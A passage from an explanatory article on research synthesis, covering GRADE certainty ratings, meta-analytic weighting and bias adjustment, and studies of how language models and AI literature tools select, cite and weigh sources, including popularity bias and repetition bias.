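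ROBINS-I also lets reviewers start non-randomised evidence at high certainty in GRADE, because it already covers confounding. They should then normally lower the rating two levels for the lack of randomisation, which brings it back to low. Schünemann and colleagues know of very few cases where a smaller reduction would be appropriate.

### Why precision is not quality

To average the studies, reviewers have to decide how much each one counts, and the standard method ignores risk of bias. Suppose the studies' estimates are independent, with effects y₁, y₂ and so on and variances v₁, v₂ and so on. If the weights w₁, w₂ and so on add up to 1, the variance of the weighted average is

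w₁²v₁ + w₂²v₂ + …

This sum is smallest when each weight is proportional to 1/v, so the method is called inverse-variance weighting. The pooled effect is the sum of the y/v values divided by the sum of the 1/v values. Its standard error is 1 divided by the square root of the sum of the 1/v values.

These weights give the most precise average, which is also the most accurate one if every study is unbiased. But a standard error measures only how much an estimate would vary by chance if researchers repeated the study. Confounding would push every repetition in the same direction, so it does not show up in the standard error. A large cohort with a standard error of 0.02 has a weight of 2,500, while a trial with a standard error of 0.10 has a weight of 100. The cohort would supply 89% of the weight in an average with three such trials, however badly confounded it was.

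The supplement example shows the effect of bias even when all the papers are equally precise. Suppose the nine cohort papers each report an effect of −0.40 and the three trials each report −0.05. Effects are in standard deviations of the symptom score, and a negative number means fewer symptoms. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.10, so every paper gets the same weight and the pooled effect is a simple average. The standard error of that average is 0.10 divided by the square root of the number of estimates, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average.

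| Estimates pooled | Calculation | Pooled effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 papers, as if independent | (9 × −0.40 + 3 × −0.05) / 12 | −0.31 | −0.37 to −0.26 |
| One for each of the 6 sources | (3 × −0.40 + 3 × −0.05) / 6 | −0.23 | −0.31 to −0.14 |
| The 3 trials alone | (3 × −0.05) / 3 | −0.05 | −0.16 to 0.06 |

Removing the duplicates is not enough, even though it cuts the cohorts' share of the weight from 75% to 50% and widens the interval. The pooled result still shows a clear benefit. If confounding explains the whole difference between the cohorts and the trials, each cohort is off by 0.35, and the average of the six sources is off by half that amount.

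A random-effects model doesn't solve the problem either. It assumes that the true effect varies from study to study and adds an estimate of that variation to each study's variance. Here all six sources still get equal weight, so the pooled effect remains −0.23, and the interval widens only to [−0.38, −0.07]. When studies differ in size, the model also makes their weights more equal, so small studies count for more whether or not they are sound.

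Under Core GRADE, reviewers turn to non-randomised studies only when trials are missing or provide evidence of low or very low certainty, and they would not average the cohorts with the trials. If the three trials were well run, their rating depends mainly on precision. If the smallest benefit patients would notice is 0.20, the trials' interval excludes a benefit that large, so the evidence can stay at high certainty that the supplement doesn't help enough to matter. If the smallest noticeable benefit is 0.10, the interval includes both a worthwhile benefit and no benefit, so the rating drops to moderate.

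### The dispute over quality scores

Reviewers could instead keep every study and give the weaker ones less weight. The simplest way is to score each study's quality between 0 and 1 and multiply its usual weight by the score. Statisticians have argued about this for decades.

Jüni and colleagues (1999) tested how much the choice of scoring scale matters by using 25 published scales to divide 17 trials into high and low quality. The trials compared a newer and an older form of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots after surgery. With six of the scales, the newer form was no better than the older one in the high-quality trials but did better in the low-quality trials. With seven others, the pattern was reversed, so a reviewer's conclusion could depend on which scale they picked.

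Part of the trouble is that many scales award points for features unrelated to bias, such as a clear description of who could take part, as *Quality of studies included*, a University of Helsinki page on meta-analysis, notes. Jüni and colleagues found no significant link between total scores and treatment effects, but one individual feature did matter. Trials in which the people assessing the outcome knew who had received which drug exaggerated the benefit by 35% on average, though with a wide margin of error. Jüni and colleagues concluded that reviewers should examine such features one at a time.

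Individual features are not reliable predictors either. The *Quality of studies included* page also cites an analysis of 276 trials in which neither blinding nor concealment of assignments was associated with effect size. How much a flaw matters may vary greatly between fields.

Greenland and O'Rourke (2001), in *On the bias produced by quality scores in meta-analysis*, raised the more basic objection that even a perfect ranking of studies would not remove bias, because a biased study still shifts the pooled result when its weight is low. In the supplement example, scoring the cohorts 0.5 and the trials 1 gives a pooled effect of −0.17, compared with −0.05 for the trials alone. Scoring the cohorts 0.1 still gives −0.08. Greenland and O'Rourke preferred to use regression to estimate how each feature of a study's design relates to its result, though that requires more studies than most reviews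 have.

Doi and Thalib (2008) defended numerical weights in *A quality-effects model for meta-analysis*. Their method redistributes weight from studies with low quality scores to the rest. They argued that reviewers who leave quality out of the weights are assuming that all the studies are equally sound. A random-effects model also changes the weights, but not on the basis of study quality.

That criticism of the standard methods is fair, but it doesn't answer Greenland and O'Rourke's objection. Biased studies keep some of their weight in the quality-effects model, and the scores still depend on someone's choice of scale. Such weights are a poor basis for the main estimate and are most useful for testing whether a conclusion holds when the weaker studies count for less.

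### Adjusting for bias or leaving studies out

In bias adjustment, reviewers estimate how far bias may have shifted each result and how unsure they are about that shift. They subtract the expected shift from the result and add the uncertainty to its variance.

Suppose reviewers of the supplement don't know whether confounding made it look better or worse in the cohorts, but estimate the standard deviation of the possible bias at 0.20. Each cohort's variance rises from 0.01 to 0.05, its weight falls from 100 to 20, and the pooled effect of the six sources becomes −0.11 (−0.21 to −0.01). This calculation treats the three cohorts' biases as independent. If the same confounding affects all three, averaging the cohorts doesn't reduce it, and the pooled effect is −0.08 (−0.18 to 0.03). If the reviewers expect confounding to have exaggerated the benefit by 0.30, the pooled effect is −0.05, the same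 as in the trials. The method makes these assumptions explicit, but in this example they determine whether the supplement appears to work.

The simplest alternative is to rely on the sounder studies. Schünemann and colleagues recommend restricting the main analysis to studies at low risk of bias where possible, and Sterne and colleagues recommend showing results separately for each level of risk. Using fewer studies makes the estimate less precise. In the supplement example, using the trials alone raises the standard error from 0.041 to 0.058.

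Guyatt and colleagues base the choice of studies on how much weight those with a low risk of bias carry in the meta-analysis. If high-risk studies carry more than about 55% or 65% of the weight, reviewers pool all the studies and usually lower the certainty rating. Otherwise, they compare the results of the two groups. If the results are similar, reviewers use all the studies without lowering the rating, since the flaws don't seem to have affected the results much. If the results differ substantially, they use only the low-risk studies.

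In a review of corticosteroids for pneumonia, the drugs shortened hospital stays by 1.0 day in three trials at low risk of bias and by 4.4 days in six trials at high risk. The reviewers relied on the low-risk trials alone because those trials had 69% of the weight. A review of the antibiotic azithromycin for gum disease had only one low-risk trial, with 28 patients and 15% of the weight. That trial's result was too imprecise to use alone, so the reviewers pooled all four trials and lowered their rating of the evidence.

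The thresholds prevent reviewers from resting a conclusion on one tiny trial, but they also let the volume of weak research influence the answer. Suppose three sound trials each find an effect of −0.05, and five equally precise but flawed trials each find −0.40. The flawed trials have 62.5% of the weight, so a reviewer using the 65% threshold would report −0.05 from the sound trials alone. One more flawed trial would raise that share to 67%, and the reviewer would then pool all nine trials and report −0.28, probably with a lower rating. Guyatt and colleagues offer the thresholds as possible values, not fixed rules. A careful reviewer would notice the jump, but software that applied the thresholds mechanically might not flag it.

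### Objections to grading

Critics argue that evidence hierarchies favour randomised trials too heavily. A system that starts all other evidence at a low rating may lead readers to dismiss good observational research, which is a particular problem for rare harms and in fields that have no trials.

Defenders reply that a rating can move from its starting level. Guyatt and colleagues list treatments whose benefits were so obvious that nobody thought a formal study worthwhile, such as insulin for diabetic ketoacidosis and adrenaline for anaphylactic shock. They also describe a study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The study had no comparison group, but bowel perforations hardly ever happen on their own within a given 30 days, so this single non-randomised study gave high-certainty evidence that colonoscopy causes about 0.85 perforations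 per 1,000 people.

These replies work best for dramatic effects. A supplement, diet or social policy that changes a risk by 20% will not reach a risk ratio of 2, so even excellent observational studies of it will usually still be rated low. The defence of that rating is that confounding can easily produce a 20% difference, and nobody can be sure that adjustment has removed it. "Low" describes how much is known, but readers can easily misread it as meaning that the researchers did poor work or that the effect is absent.

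Others think GRADE is too lenient in practice. In a letter responding to *Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, Hultcrantz and colleagues, 2025), a reader complains that people often use GRADE to lend credibility to flawed studies. Cochrane reviewers must justify and document every rating, which offers some protection, but only to readers who check the reasons behind the rating.

Grading also relies on judgement at almost every step. According to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*, two people may reasonably give the same evidence different ratings, and Guyatt and colleagues cite studies that found low agreement between people using RoB 2. They also found that review teams use different thresholds for high risk of bias. A review of stomach-protecting drugs in intensive care counted a trial as high risk if it had one serious flaw. A review of red meat required two flaws out of seven, and a review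 of antipsychotic drugs and fractures required three out of eight. A study with two serious flaws would be rated high risk under the first two standards and low risk under the third.

The usual reply is that judgement is unavoidable and GRADE at least makes it visible. If two teams disagree, readers can find the step where their judgements differed, which they can't do with a narrative review. Cochrane also advises having two people rate the evidence independently and then agree on any downgrades. These practices make ratings easier to challenge, but they don't show that the ratings are correct. Guyatt and colleagues accept a threshold of one or two flaws and call anything higher questionable. They don't think the choice between one and two can be settled, because nobody knows how often a risk of bias leads to actual bias.

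## Which papers do AI tools find and cite?

Reviewers can only grade the studies they see, and AI tools can leave out sound studies long before then. A chatbot without search names papers from memory. A search tool ranks hundreds or thousands of candidates and keeps a few dozen, and a language model then picks which of those to cite. Popular papers have an advantage at every one of these stages, but for different reasons.

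### Recall from memory

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, and each prediction slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model. A famous paper's title and authors appear in thousands of reference lists, so training reinforces that wording much more than the details of a paper with three citations. When a user asks for references, the model can usually reproduce the famous title, but it may omit or garble the obscure one.

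Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references in four fields and checked 69,557 citations against three databases. Depending on the model, the median confirmed reference had been cited 359 to 1,132 times, compared with field medians that Naser puts at 50 to 100. Between 77% and 92% of the confirmed references were open access, compared with 50% to 55% of the published literature.

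These figures probably overstate the bias, because the prompts asked for "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational" references, and a librarian would also have answered with highly cited papers. The checking procedure may have favoured famous papers too. If a model cited a real but obscure paper under the wrong title, the citation could count as fabricated and drop out of the median. More than half of the "fabricated" citations were near matches to real papers.

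Other patterns in the audit fit the idea that models reproduce the papers that appeared most often in their training data. All ten models fabricated more references when asked for recent work than for seminal work, by 19 percentage points overall. They fabricated least in AI and language processing (27%) and most in structural engineering (50%), which has less of its literature online. Naser did not check how often each paper appeared in the training data, so this explanation is untested.

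Screening out fabricated references may strengthen the preference for famous papers. Titles that only one model produced matched real papers 16.5% of the time, compared with 95.6% for titles that three or more models produced. Agreement between models is a good sign that a paper exists, but a user who keeps only the references several models agree on will probably keep the most widely mentioned papers, whether or not they are the soundest.

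In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) credit Algaba and colleagues (2025) with finding that models' reference lists resemble human ones but lean further towards highly cited work. For their own experiment, Liu, Chen and colleagues deleted citing sentences from 1,746 papers on language technology and had six models fill each gap with the same number of real papers. The instructions did not ask for influential work, which avoids the problem with Naser's prompts. The difference in citation counts was largest in sentences that cite a paper for support, where the models' choices had up to 4.5 times as many citations as the human authors' choices.

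The human choices are also an imperfect standard. Authors cited themselves or a direct collaborator in 7% to 10% of cases, while the models did so in less than 2%. Some of the famous papers may have been better references than a colleague's minor one, but fame is weak evidence of that, since citation counts are of little or no use in predicting whether a finding will replicate.

An earlier experiment seems to contradict these results. Tian, Liu and Bu (2024), in *The Unique Taste of LLMs for Papers*, found that chatbots recommended papers with fewer citations than the classics in four areas of AI. However, they had identified the classics by sorting papers by citation count and then screening them by hand. Almost any other reading list would have fewer citations than one chosen that way, so the chatbots could still have favored highly cited papers.

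### How literature tools rank papers

Searching a database can turn up papers that a model would never recall, but search tools often rank the results partly by citation count. Elicit ranks papers by how closely their meaning matches the query and also uses "features like citation count and recency". Keenious, a tool that recommends research articles, ranks more-cited publications higher and gives small boosts to recent papers and to journals on an official Norwegian list. It also uses a citation score that compares each paper with others of the same field, year and type. This score is fairer to small fields and new papers, but it still rewards popularity within a field.

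Consensus takes about 1,500 papers from its initial search and reorders them. Tay (2025), in *Access to Consensus Pro via SMU Libraries*, quotes the company as saying it ranks papers partly by "how strong the research is". According to Tay's longer review, the ranking is based on the study's design as well as citation counts, recency and the journal's reputation. Consensus then selects up to 10 papers to summarise in its quickest mode, 20 in the middle one and 50 in the most thorough.

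Reviewers using GRADE would recognise only one of these signals, study design, and it doesn't show whether the researchers ran the study well. Consensus also labels journals "rigorous" if they are in the top half on SciScore, an automated check of whether papers report details such as randomisation, blinding and sample size calculations. Reporting a sample size calculation doesn't protect a result from bias, and Tay objects that even the most rigorous journals publish weak papers.

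Ranking can do more damage than vote counting. Suppose a tool ranks papers mainly by citations and summarises only the top ten. If the three supplement trials in the twelve-paper example are newer and less cited than the nine cohort papers, the tool would keep all nine cohort papers but only one trial. A meter would then show 90% "yes" instead of 75%, and the written answer would leave out two sound trials.

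Some tools also find papers by following citations. OpenAI, whose models Consensus uses, describes a search agent that searches the citation graph as well as the paper index. Such a search can reach a widely cited paper from many others, but it can't reach a critical study through papers that should have cited it and didn't. In the run that Tay followed, though, searches by keyword and meaning found far more papers than following citations did.

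Access affects what a tool can do with a paper it has found. Like Consensus, Elicit uses the abstract when it doesn't have the full text, according to its guide *Analyze research papers at superhuman speed*. Undermind fetches open-access PDFs and leaves users to upload the rest, according to its page *AI built for scientific literature*. A free paper gives the model more to extract and quote, even if it isn't a better paper.

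Abstracts are also a poor basis for judging quality. They rarely state how a trial concealed its treatment assignments or how many participants dropped out, and authors choose which results to include. A tool with only the abstracts of the antidepressant trials would probably have missed that some articles had replaced their planned outcome with a more favourable one.

Trial registries can help because they include trials that no journal has published. Elicit can search more than 545,000 records from ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry. But Elicit warns in its guidance on systematic reviews that automated searches may retrieve fewer clinical trial reports and less "grey literature", which is research published outside journals and books.

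Tay points out that Consensus's yes/no meter doesn't weight its percentages by study quality or sample size. When Tay asked whether personality traits influence career success, the meter showed 94% "yes", or 16 of 17 papers. Only three of the 16 had a design in Consensus's top tier. Consensus displays that number, along with average journal rank and citation counts, but doesn't use it to calculate the 94%. The long reports colour each citation green, yellow, orange or red according to the meter's labels, so green shows that a paper agrees with the claim, however strong or weak its evidence.

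### Eleven models with the same favourites

Even if a search ranked papers perfectly, a language model would still have to choose which ones to cite. *Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2026) shows that irrelevant details can affect that choice. The study tested four models, all since replaced by newer ones. It gave them the titles and abstracts of 660 articles from 22 fields, along with candidate references under invented male or female author names. Every reference appeared under both kinds of name, so the quality of the papers can't explain any difference. When one gender outnumbered the other, GPT-4o chose papers with male names more often than their share of the candidates would predict. When male names were the majority among at least 30 candidates, three of the four models favoured papers with male names. None of the models showed a significant preference when the numbers were equal.

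In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed signs of fame from the papers they showed to AI models. They collected 120 papers on knowledge distillation, which trains a small AI model to imitate a larger one. Each paper had between 50 and 500 citations, which excluded obscure papers and classics. The models saw the real titles and abstracts, but with invented authors, randomly assigned years and no journal names or citation counts.

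Each of 11 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic received 120 prompts, half asking for a short literature review and half for a position piece. Every prompt came with a random panel of 30 papers, and the model could cite at most 10 of them. The limit was essential because, in trial runs without it, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no measurable preference.

The researchers compared each model's choices with a random selection of the same number of papers from the same panels. With random selection, the 12 most-cited papers would receive 15.6% of all citations, but each model's top 12 received between 23.3% and 30.2%. Each model also left between 2 and 20 papers uncited.

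Luck can't explain those ignored papers. A given paper has a 1 in 4 chance of appearing in a panel, and a tool choosing at random would then cite it about 1 time in 3, so its chance of being cited is about 1 in 12 per prompt. The probability of it going uncited in all 120 prompts is (11/12)¹²⁰, or about 0.00003. Across 120 papers, the expected number without a single citation is therefore 0.0035.

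Eight experts in the field also completed 53 of the prompts. The table compares their choices with the models' on the same 53.

| Chooser | Share of citations to the 12 most-cited papers | Papers never chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 18.7% | 1.6 |
| Experts, combined | 18.9% | 2 |
| Each of the 11 models | 24.5% to 31.9% | 8 to 26 |

The experts only selected papers, while the models also wrote a text citing them. When the models repeated the task without writing anything, their choices were about as concentrated as before.

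The models also tended to cite the same papers. For each model, Alemohammad and colleagues calculated how much more or less often it cited each paper than it would have by choosing at random. These differences had an average correlation of 0.65 between models, or 0.71 after correction for random noise. Models from different companies agreed almost as much as models from the same company. When a paper appeared in a panel, all 11 models cited it 2.5% of the time. If the models chose independently, this would happen about 5 times in a million.

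Asking several models for references therefore adds less variety than it seems to. By the formula for papers with correlated errors, 11 models with correlations of 0.65 to 0.71 are equivalent to only about 1.4 or 1.5 independent ones. Mixing all 11 equally removed 28% of the excess concentration, whereas mixing 11 models with unrelated preferences would have removed about 91%. The best mixture removed 45%, only slightly more than the 40% removed by using the least concentrated model alone.

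The preferences depended mainly on the papers' content. Models tended to favour papers on core methods and theory over applied work, such as a paper on 3D object detection. When the researchers paraphrased every title and abstract, GPT-5 mini's preferences barely changed. When they moved each title and abstract to a different record, with a different invented author and year, the preferences moved with the text.

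These results could mean either that the models learned from their training data which ideas the field cites, or that they all favour papers that look citable. The design rules out search rankings, visible prestige and invented references as causes, but the favoured papers may have been better than the others, because nobody independently rated their quality.

The experts' choices don't settle that question either. They suggest that competent readers would not automatically choose the papers the models favoured, but they showed no stable pattern. One person completed 41 of the 53 prompts, and the study could have missed a weak shared preference. The study also covers a single topic, and papers on core methods may suit a general review of it. In a review of whether a method works in practice, a preference for those papers could leave out the most relevant evidence.

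### Fewer critical citations

A model can also change the purpose of a citation. Liu and colleagues used a separate language model to classify the original sentences and the models' replacements by whether they cited a paper for support, contrasted with or criticised it, or only mentioned it (neutral). The human authors' citations were 21% supporting, 19% contrasting and 60% neutral. All six models wrote fewer contrasting citations (11% to 17%), and five wrote more supporting ones (up to 41%).

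When the human-written sentence was contrasting, the model's version was also contrasting only 35% to 51% of the time and was supporting 13% to 31% of the time. Changes from support to contrast happened in 4% to 8% of cases. In one example, the human-written sentence cited research showing that language models lack a working "theory of mind", the ability to reason about what others think. GPT-5.1 instead cited a paper suggesting that such an ability may have emerged.

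The models had less information than the authors: only the paper's title, venue and year, the section heading and the sentences on either side of the gap. That probably explains some of the lost criticism. But missing information alone should have led to more neutral mentions, the most common type of citation, and most of the models shifted towards support instead. Giving GPT-5.1 live web search made almost no difference to this shift.

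The labels came from a language model, which might label other models' prose as more positive than it is. To check this, three people labelled a sample of 90 sentences without seeing the model's labels. The model's labels matched the human majority labels with a kappa of 0.60, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The human majority labels also showed the change in tone, with contrasting citations falling from 26% to 18% and supporting ones rising from 37% to 55% in the 77 cases where GPT-5.1 supplied a replacement.

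All the papers came from three language-technology conferences, where a contrasting citation often names a rival method that the authors claim to outperform. Omitting that kind of citation matters less than omitting a failed replication, and the study doesn't separate the two. But human authors already neglect evidence against a claim, as in the literature on β amyloid in muscle disease, so omitting even a little more of it could make a disputed claim look settled.

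### When AI-written papers join the literature

Alemohammad and colleagues repeated their experiment for another 11 rounds to see what happens when models cite each other's work. The 120 papers that a model wrote in each round joined the catalogue for the next, and the panels of 30 were still random. The researchers used only four OpenAI and four Google models because the Anthropic models did not reliably keep to the ten-citation limit.

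| | Start | After 11 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Real papers in the catalogue | 120 of 120 | 120 of 1,440 (8.3%) |
| Real papers in an average panel of 30 | 30 | 2.4 |
| Chance that a model cites a real paper it is shown | 33% | 63% |
| Real papers' share of all citations | 100% | 15.6% |

The fall to 15.6% looks like a preference for AI-written papers, but it comes from dilution. By the end, an indifferent chooser would have given the real papers only about 8% of citations, so the models cited them almost twice as often as chance would predict. (The top 12 papers' share under indifferent choice in the original experiment was also 15.6%, but that is a coincidence.)

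The models cited each real paper more often because it had fewer strong competitors. A model with a slight preference for real papers can cite both if it is given only two, but if it is given 20, it must leave out at least half because it has only ten citations. The researchers tested this explanation by comparing panels within the same round, where the number of real papers varied by chance. In the model with the strongest effect, each additional real paper in a panel lowered another real paper's chance of being cited by about 3 percentage points. In the models with almost no preference for real papers, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

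The real papers may have been better than the AI-written ones. After one round, when half the catalogue was AI-written, the models cited both kinds at almost the same rate. In the final round, they cited first-generation AI papers 40% of the time they saw them and most later generations about 28% of the time. This gap could be because papers written from other AI-written papers were worse, but the experiment did not measure their quality.

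The models also agreed much less about AI-written papers than about real ones. The correlation between their citation rates was 0.20 for AI-written papers and 0.68 for real ones. This fits the idea that the models' shared preferences come partly from what they learned about the real literature in training, though Alemohammad and colleagues leave the cause open.

The simulation leaves out a possible feedback loop. In the experiment, a citation never made a paper more likely to appear in a later panel. In practice, if researchers publish a draft with the references a model chose, those papers gain citations. Consensus, Elicit and Keenious would then rank them higher, and more authors and AI tools would find them. The published drafts could also become training data, which would make the same references easier for later models to recall. None of these studies tracked whether model-chosen references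 were published, and authors may delete or replace many of them, so the strength of this loop is unknown.

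## Do language models mistake repetition for confirmation?

After a tool selects its documents, a language model has to resolve any disagreements between them. A claim that appears in three documents may have three independent sources, or one source and two copies. A model has repetition bias if it favours a claim because the claim appears more often in its input, even when the repetitions add no evidence.

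Small and mid-sized models often have a strong repetition bias. Two of the newest large models weigh repeated reports almost perfectly if the prompt states how the reports depend on each other, but research papers rarely come with that information.

### Two sources or one source twice

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download. They had between 3 and 72 billion parameters, a rough measure of a model's size. Each model saw two tables that disagreed on one detail, such as a person's nationality, and had to pick one of the two answers. The researchers invented the people, buildings and events so that no model could answer from memory, and they made both answers equally plausible.

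The researchers first recorded how likely the model was to pick each answer when neither table had a source. They then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how far the probabilities moved. They did this for 7,440 pairs of tables, showing each pair in both orders because models often favour whichever answer comes first.

All 13 models favoured a table with a source over one without. Eleven favoured government agencies and newspapers over named individuals and social media accounts, and government agencies came first in the combined ranking. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", 11 of the 13 models produced the same ranking. Most of the 13 rarely used the new option, even though they had no good basis for a choice.

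In the next experiment, a government agency supported one answer and social media accounts supported the other. Three versions separated the number of accounts from the number of times their table appeared. The last column shows the shift relative to one account with one table, averaged over the models.

| Version | Accounts | Copies of their table | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate tables | 2 | 2 | 33.9 points |
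| One merged table | 2 | 1 | 6.2 points |
| One source repeated | 1 | 2 | 30.0 points |

With two copies of the table, every model switched to the social media answer, whether the copies came from two accounts or one. With the merged table, the models kept the government's answer.

Adding a second account moved the models by roughly 4 to 6 points, while adding a second copy of the first account moved them by roughly 28 to 30. A careful reader would respond more to the second account, because it may add information that a copy can't. The merged table may understate the effect of a second account, because the second account's name appeared only in the table's header. That can't explain the result in the third version, which had no second account.

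Repetition also outweighed having a source. When the table without a source appeared twice, most models preferred it to a table with one.

### Instructions and retraining

Schuster and colleagues instructed models to identify the sources behind each answer and assess their credibility, warning that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". This weakened the bias, but in most cases not enough to restore the original ranking of sources.

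They then retrained Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest of the 13 models. One copy of it, the "teacher", stayed as it was and saw each conflict without repetition. The other copy, the "student", saw the same conflict both with and without a repeated table. Training adjusted the student to make this quantity as small as possible:

0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

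D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term keeps the student's ordinary source preferences close to the teacher's. The second penalises the student for changing its answer when a table appears twice.

The training examples used newspapers and named individuals, and the test used government agencies and social media accounts. These are the results of retraining combined with a prompt to consider credibility, in percentage points:

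| Comparison | Shift from repetition, before | After | Preference for government, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government and no source | 45.9 | 9.6 | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| Government and social media | 33.2 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 9.1 |

The first row gives the study's headline figure, a 79.2% reduction in repetition bias, and the second row gives a 78.3% reduction. Both come from a single small model answering questions about tidy tables. Schuster and colleagues point out that deleting duplicate tables would have worked just as well in this setting. Deleting duplicates is harder in real collections, where copies are seldom identical and a second source may deserve some weight. The method also treats the teacher's source preferences as correct, so it can stop a model from counting a copy twice but can't determine which source is right.

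### Paraphrases and different documents

Research papers rarely repeat each other word for word. Three papers on one cohort describe the same people in different words, so paraphrases resemble repetition in the research literature more closely than exact copies do.

In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) tested four models on GroupQA, a dataset of 1,635 contested yes/no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 web documents that argue for one side or the other. The models first answered from memory. Naphade then gave them up to ten documents that argued against their answer, using either different documents or paraphrases of a single document.

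Different documents changed the models' answers on 63% to 68% of questions, while paraphrases changed them on 70% to 77%. Every model changed its answers more often in response to paraphrases, by 6 to 12 percentage points. Naphade concludes that the models confuse repetition with consensus.

With only one or two documents, different documents persuaded Llama-3.1-70B more than paraphrases did, but with more documents, paraphrases were more persuasive. The questions had fewer than five documents per side on average, though, so different documents may have run out sooner than paraphrases, which would exaggerate the gap. When the model started with one document on each side, it changed its answer less often, and different documents were again more persuasive. Smaller models didn't show this improvement consistently.

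Asking the models to reason step by step moved their probabilities by less than half a point on average. This is weak evidence about reasoning, because the models were asked to reason only after they had answered. A model that reasons before it answers could behave differently.

Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, seem to contradict Naphade. They asked four small models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, 1,900 questions about fictional events and gave them up to five documents that all supported the correct answer. Some sets contained copies of one document, others paraphrases of it, and others documents from different genres, such as a news story, a blog post and an encyclopedia entry.

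| Documents given to Llama-3.1-8B | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One document | 72.6% |
| Five copies of it | 72.1% |
| Five paraphrases of it | 71.6% |
| Five documents from different genres | 87.8% |

Copies and paraphrases made little difference to the other models either. All four models were 12 to 25 points more accurate with five different documents than with five copies of one document.

The two studies measured different things. In Naphade's experiment, repetition could decide whether a model kept its first answer or switched to the opposite one. Ross and colleagues gave the models no evidence against the correct answer, so a wrong answer usually meant that the model had failed to find or understand the relevant passage. A second copy of a passage doesn't make it easier to understand. Repetition can therefore make a model more likely to accept a claim without making it better at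 understanding the evidence.

Ross and colleagues credit the improvement to diversity itself, but their results suggest a simpler explanation, that much of the gain may come from having one clear document in the set. Some genres were much easier for the models than others, and every set of five genres included an encyclopedia entry. Llama-3.1-8B answered 85% of questions correctly from an encyclopedia entry alone and 62% from a social media post. The gain remained when the researchers repeated the test on 252 questions after excluding documents that contained the answer's exact or nearly exact words. That rules out simple word matching, but one document could still have explained the fact more clearly than the rest.

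### Copies from one outlet or several

A third kind of test measures whether a model believes a claim that nothing contradicts. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) showed four models news reports from invented outlets. The reports contained 80 false claims about invented people, and the models answered "true" or "false".

| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
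|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 64% |
| Three copies, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 61% |
| Three copies, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 76% |
| Three wordings, three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% |
| Three copies with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 0% |

The percentages are the shares of false claims that each model accepted. The fourth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, already accepted 93% after a single report, which left little room for repetition to increase its share.

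The result for Llama 3.2 3B seems inconsistent with that of Schuster and colleagues, who tested the same model. In their experiment, repeating a table under one account's name was enough to change the model's preference. In the experiment by Metales and colleagues, three copies from a single outlet did not lead it to accept any claims. The tasks differ in ways that could explain this. Schuster and colleagues made the model choose between two rival answers, so a small effect could change its choice, whereas Metales and colleagues presented a single claim that the model could reject. Neither study tested that explanation.

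Forcing a model to choose an answer can also hide the bias. With forced answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro's increase from 64% after one report to 76% after three copies was not statistically significant. When Metales and colleagues allowed "unsure" as an answer, the model called 11% of the claims true after one report, 59% after three copies and 100% after three differently worded reports. The different wordings gave no more evidence of independent reporting than the copies did. In a synthesis, several papers restating one dataset in different words could therefore sway such a model more than obvious duplicates would.

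The note about shared origin made Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrect. Three copies of one source should have led the model to accept about as many claims as one report did, but it rejected every claim, including true ones about invented people. It seems to have treated the note as a warning about the story. Llama 3.2 3B and phi4 accepted about as many claims with the note as without it.

### Tests on larger and newer models

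Most of this evidence comes from models that are well behind the current leaders and that gave short answers with little or no reasoning. Two studies from late 2026 tested newer models.

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models fictional cases in which the evidence didn't settle the answer. A typical question was whether a binder was in the upper or the lower cabinet. The researchers changed one feature of a case at a time and measured how often the model's choice changed:

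- They swapped the sources' track records, so that the source with seven correct reports out of eight became the one with four out of eight, and vice versa.
- They made the evidence clearer, by giving the full identifier of the object instead of part of it.
- They repeated a report, then had a second speaker pass on the same observation, then gave the second speaker a separate observation.

The table shows the effects, in percentage points, for five of the models on the 300 most tightly controlled cases. Each number in the last three columns is the change from the previous step.

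| Model | Track records swapped | Clearer evidence | Report repeated | Second speaker, same observation | Separate observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 4.8 | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.0 | 8.7 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 73.0 | 12.0 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.7 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 5.7 | 58.7 |

A separate observation had a larger effect than a repeated report in all five models, so they distinguished new evidence from old. Claude Opus 4.7 still had a clear repetition bias. Repeating a report moved GPT-6 Sol's choices in the opposite direction from a separate observation, which is also an error because repetition should not affect the choice.

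The models also differed in how they used track records. All five identified the more reliable source at least 98% of the time when asked directly. Swapping the sources' track records changed GPT-6 Sol's choice every time, as it would for any model that always followed the more reliable source. The swap almost never changed Qwen3.5-27B's choice. A model can therefore identify the more accurate source when asked without using that information to choose an answer.

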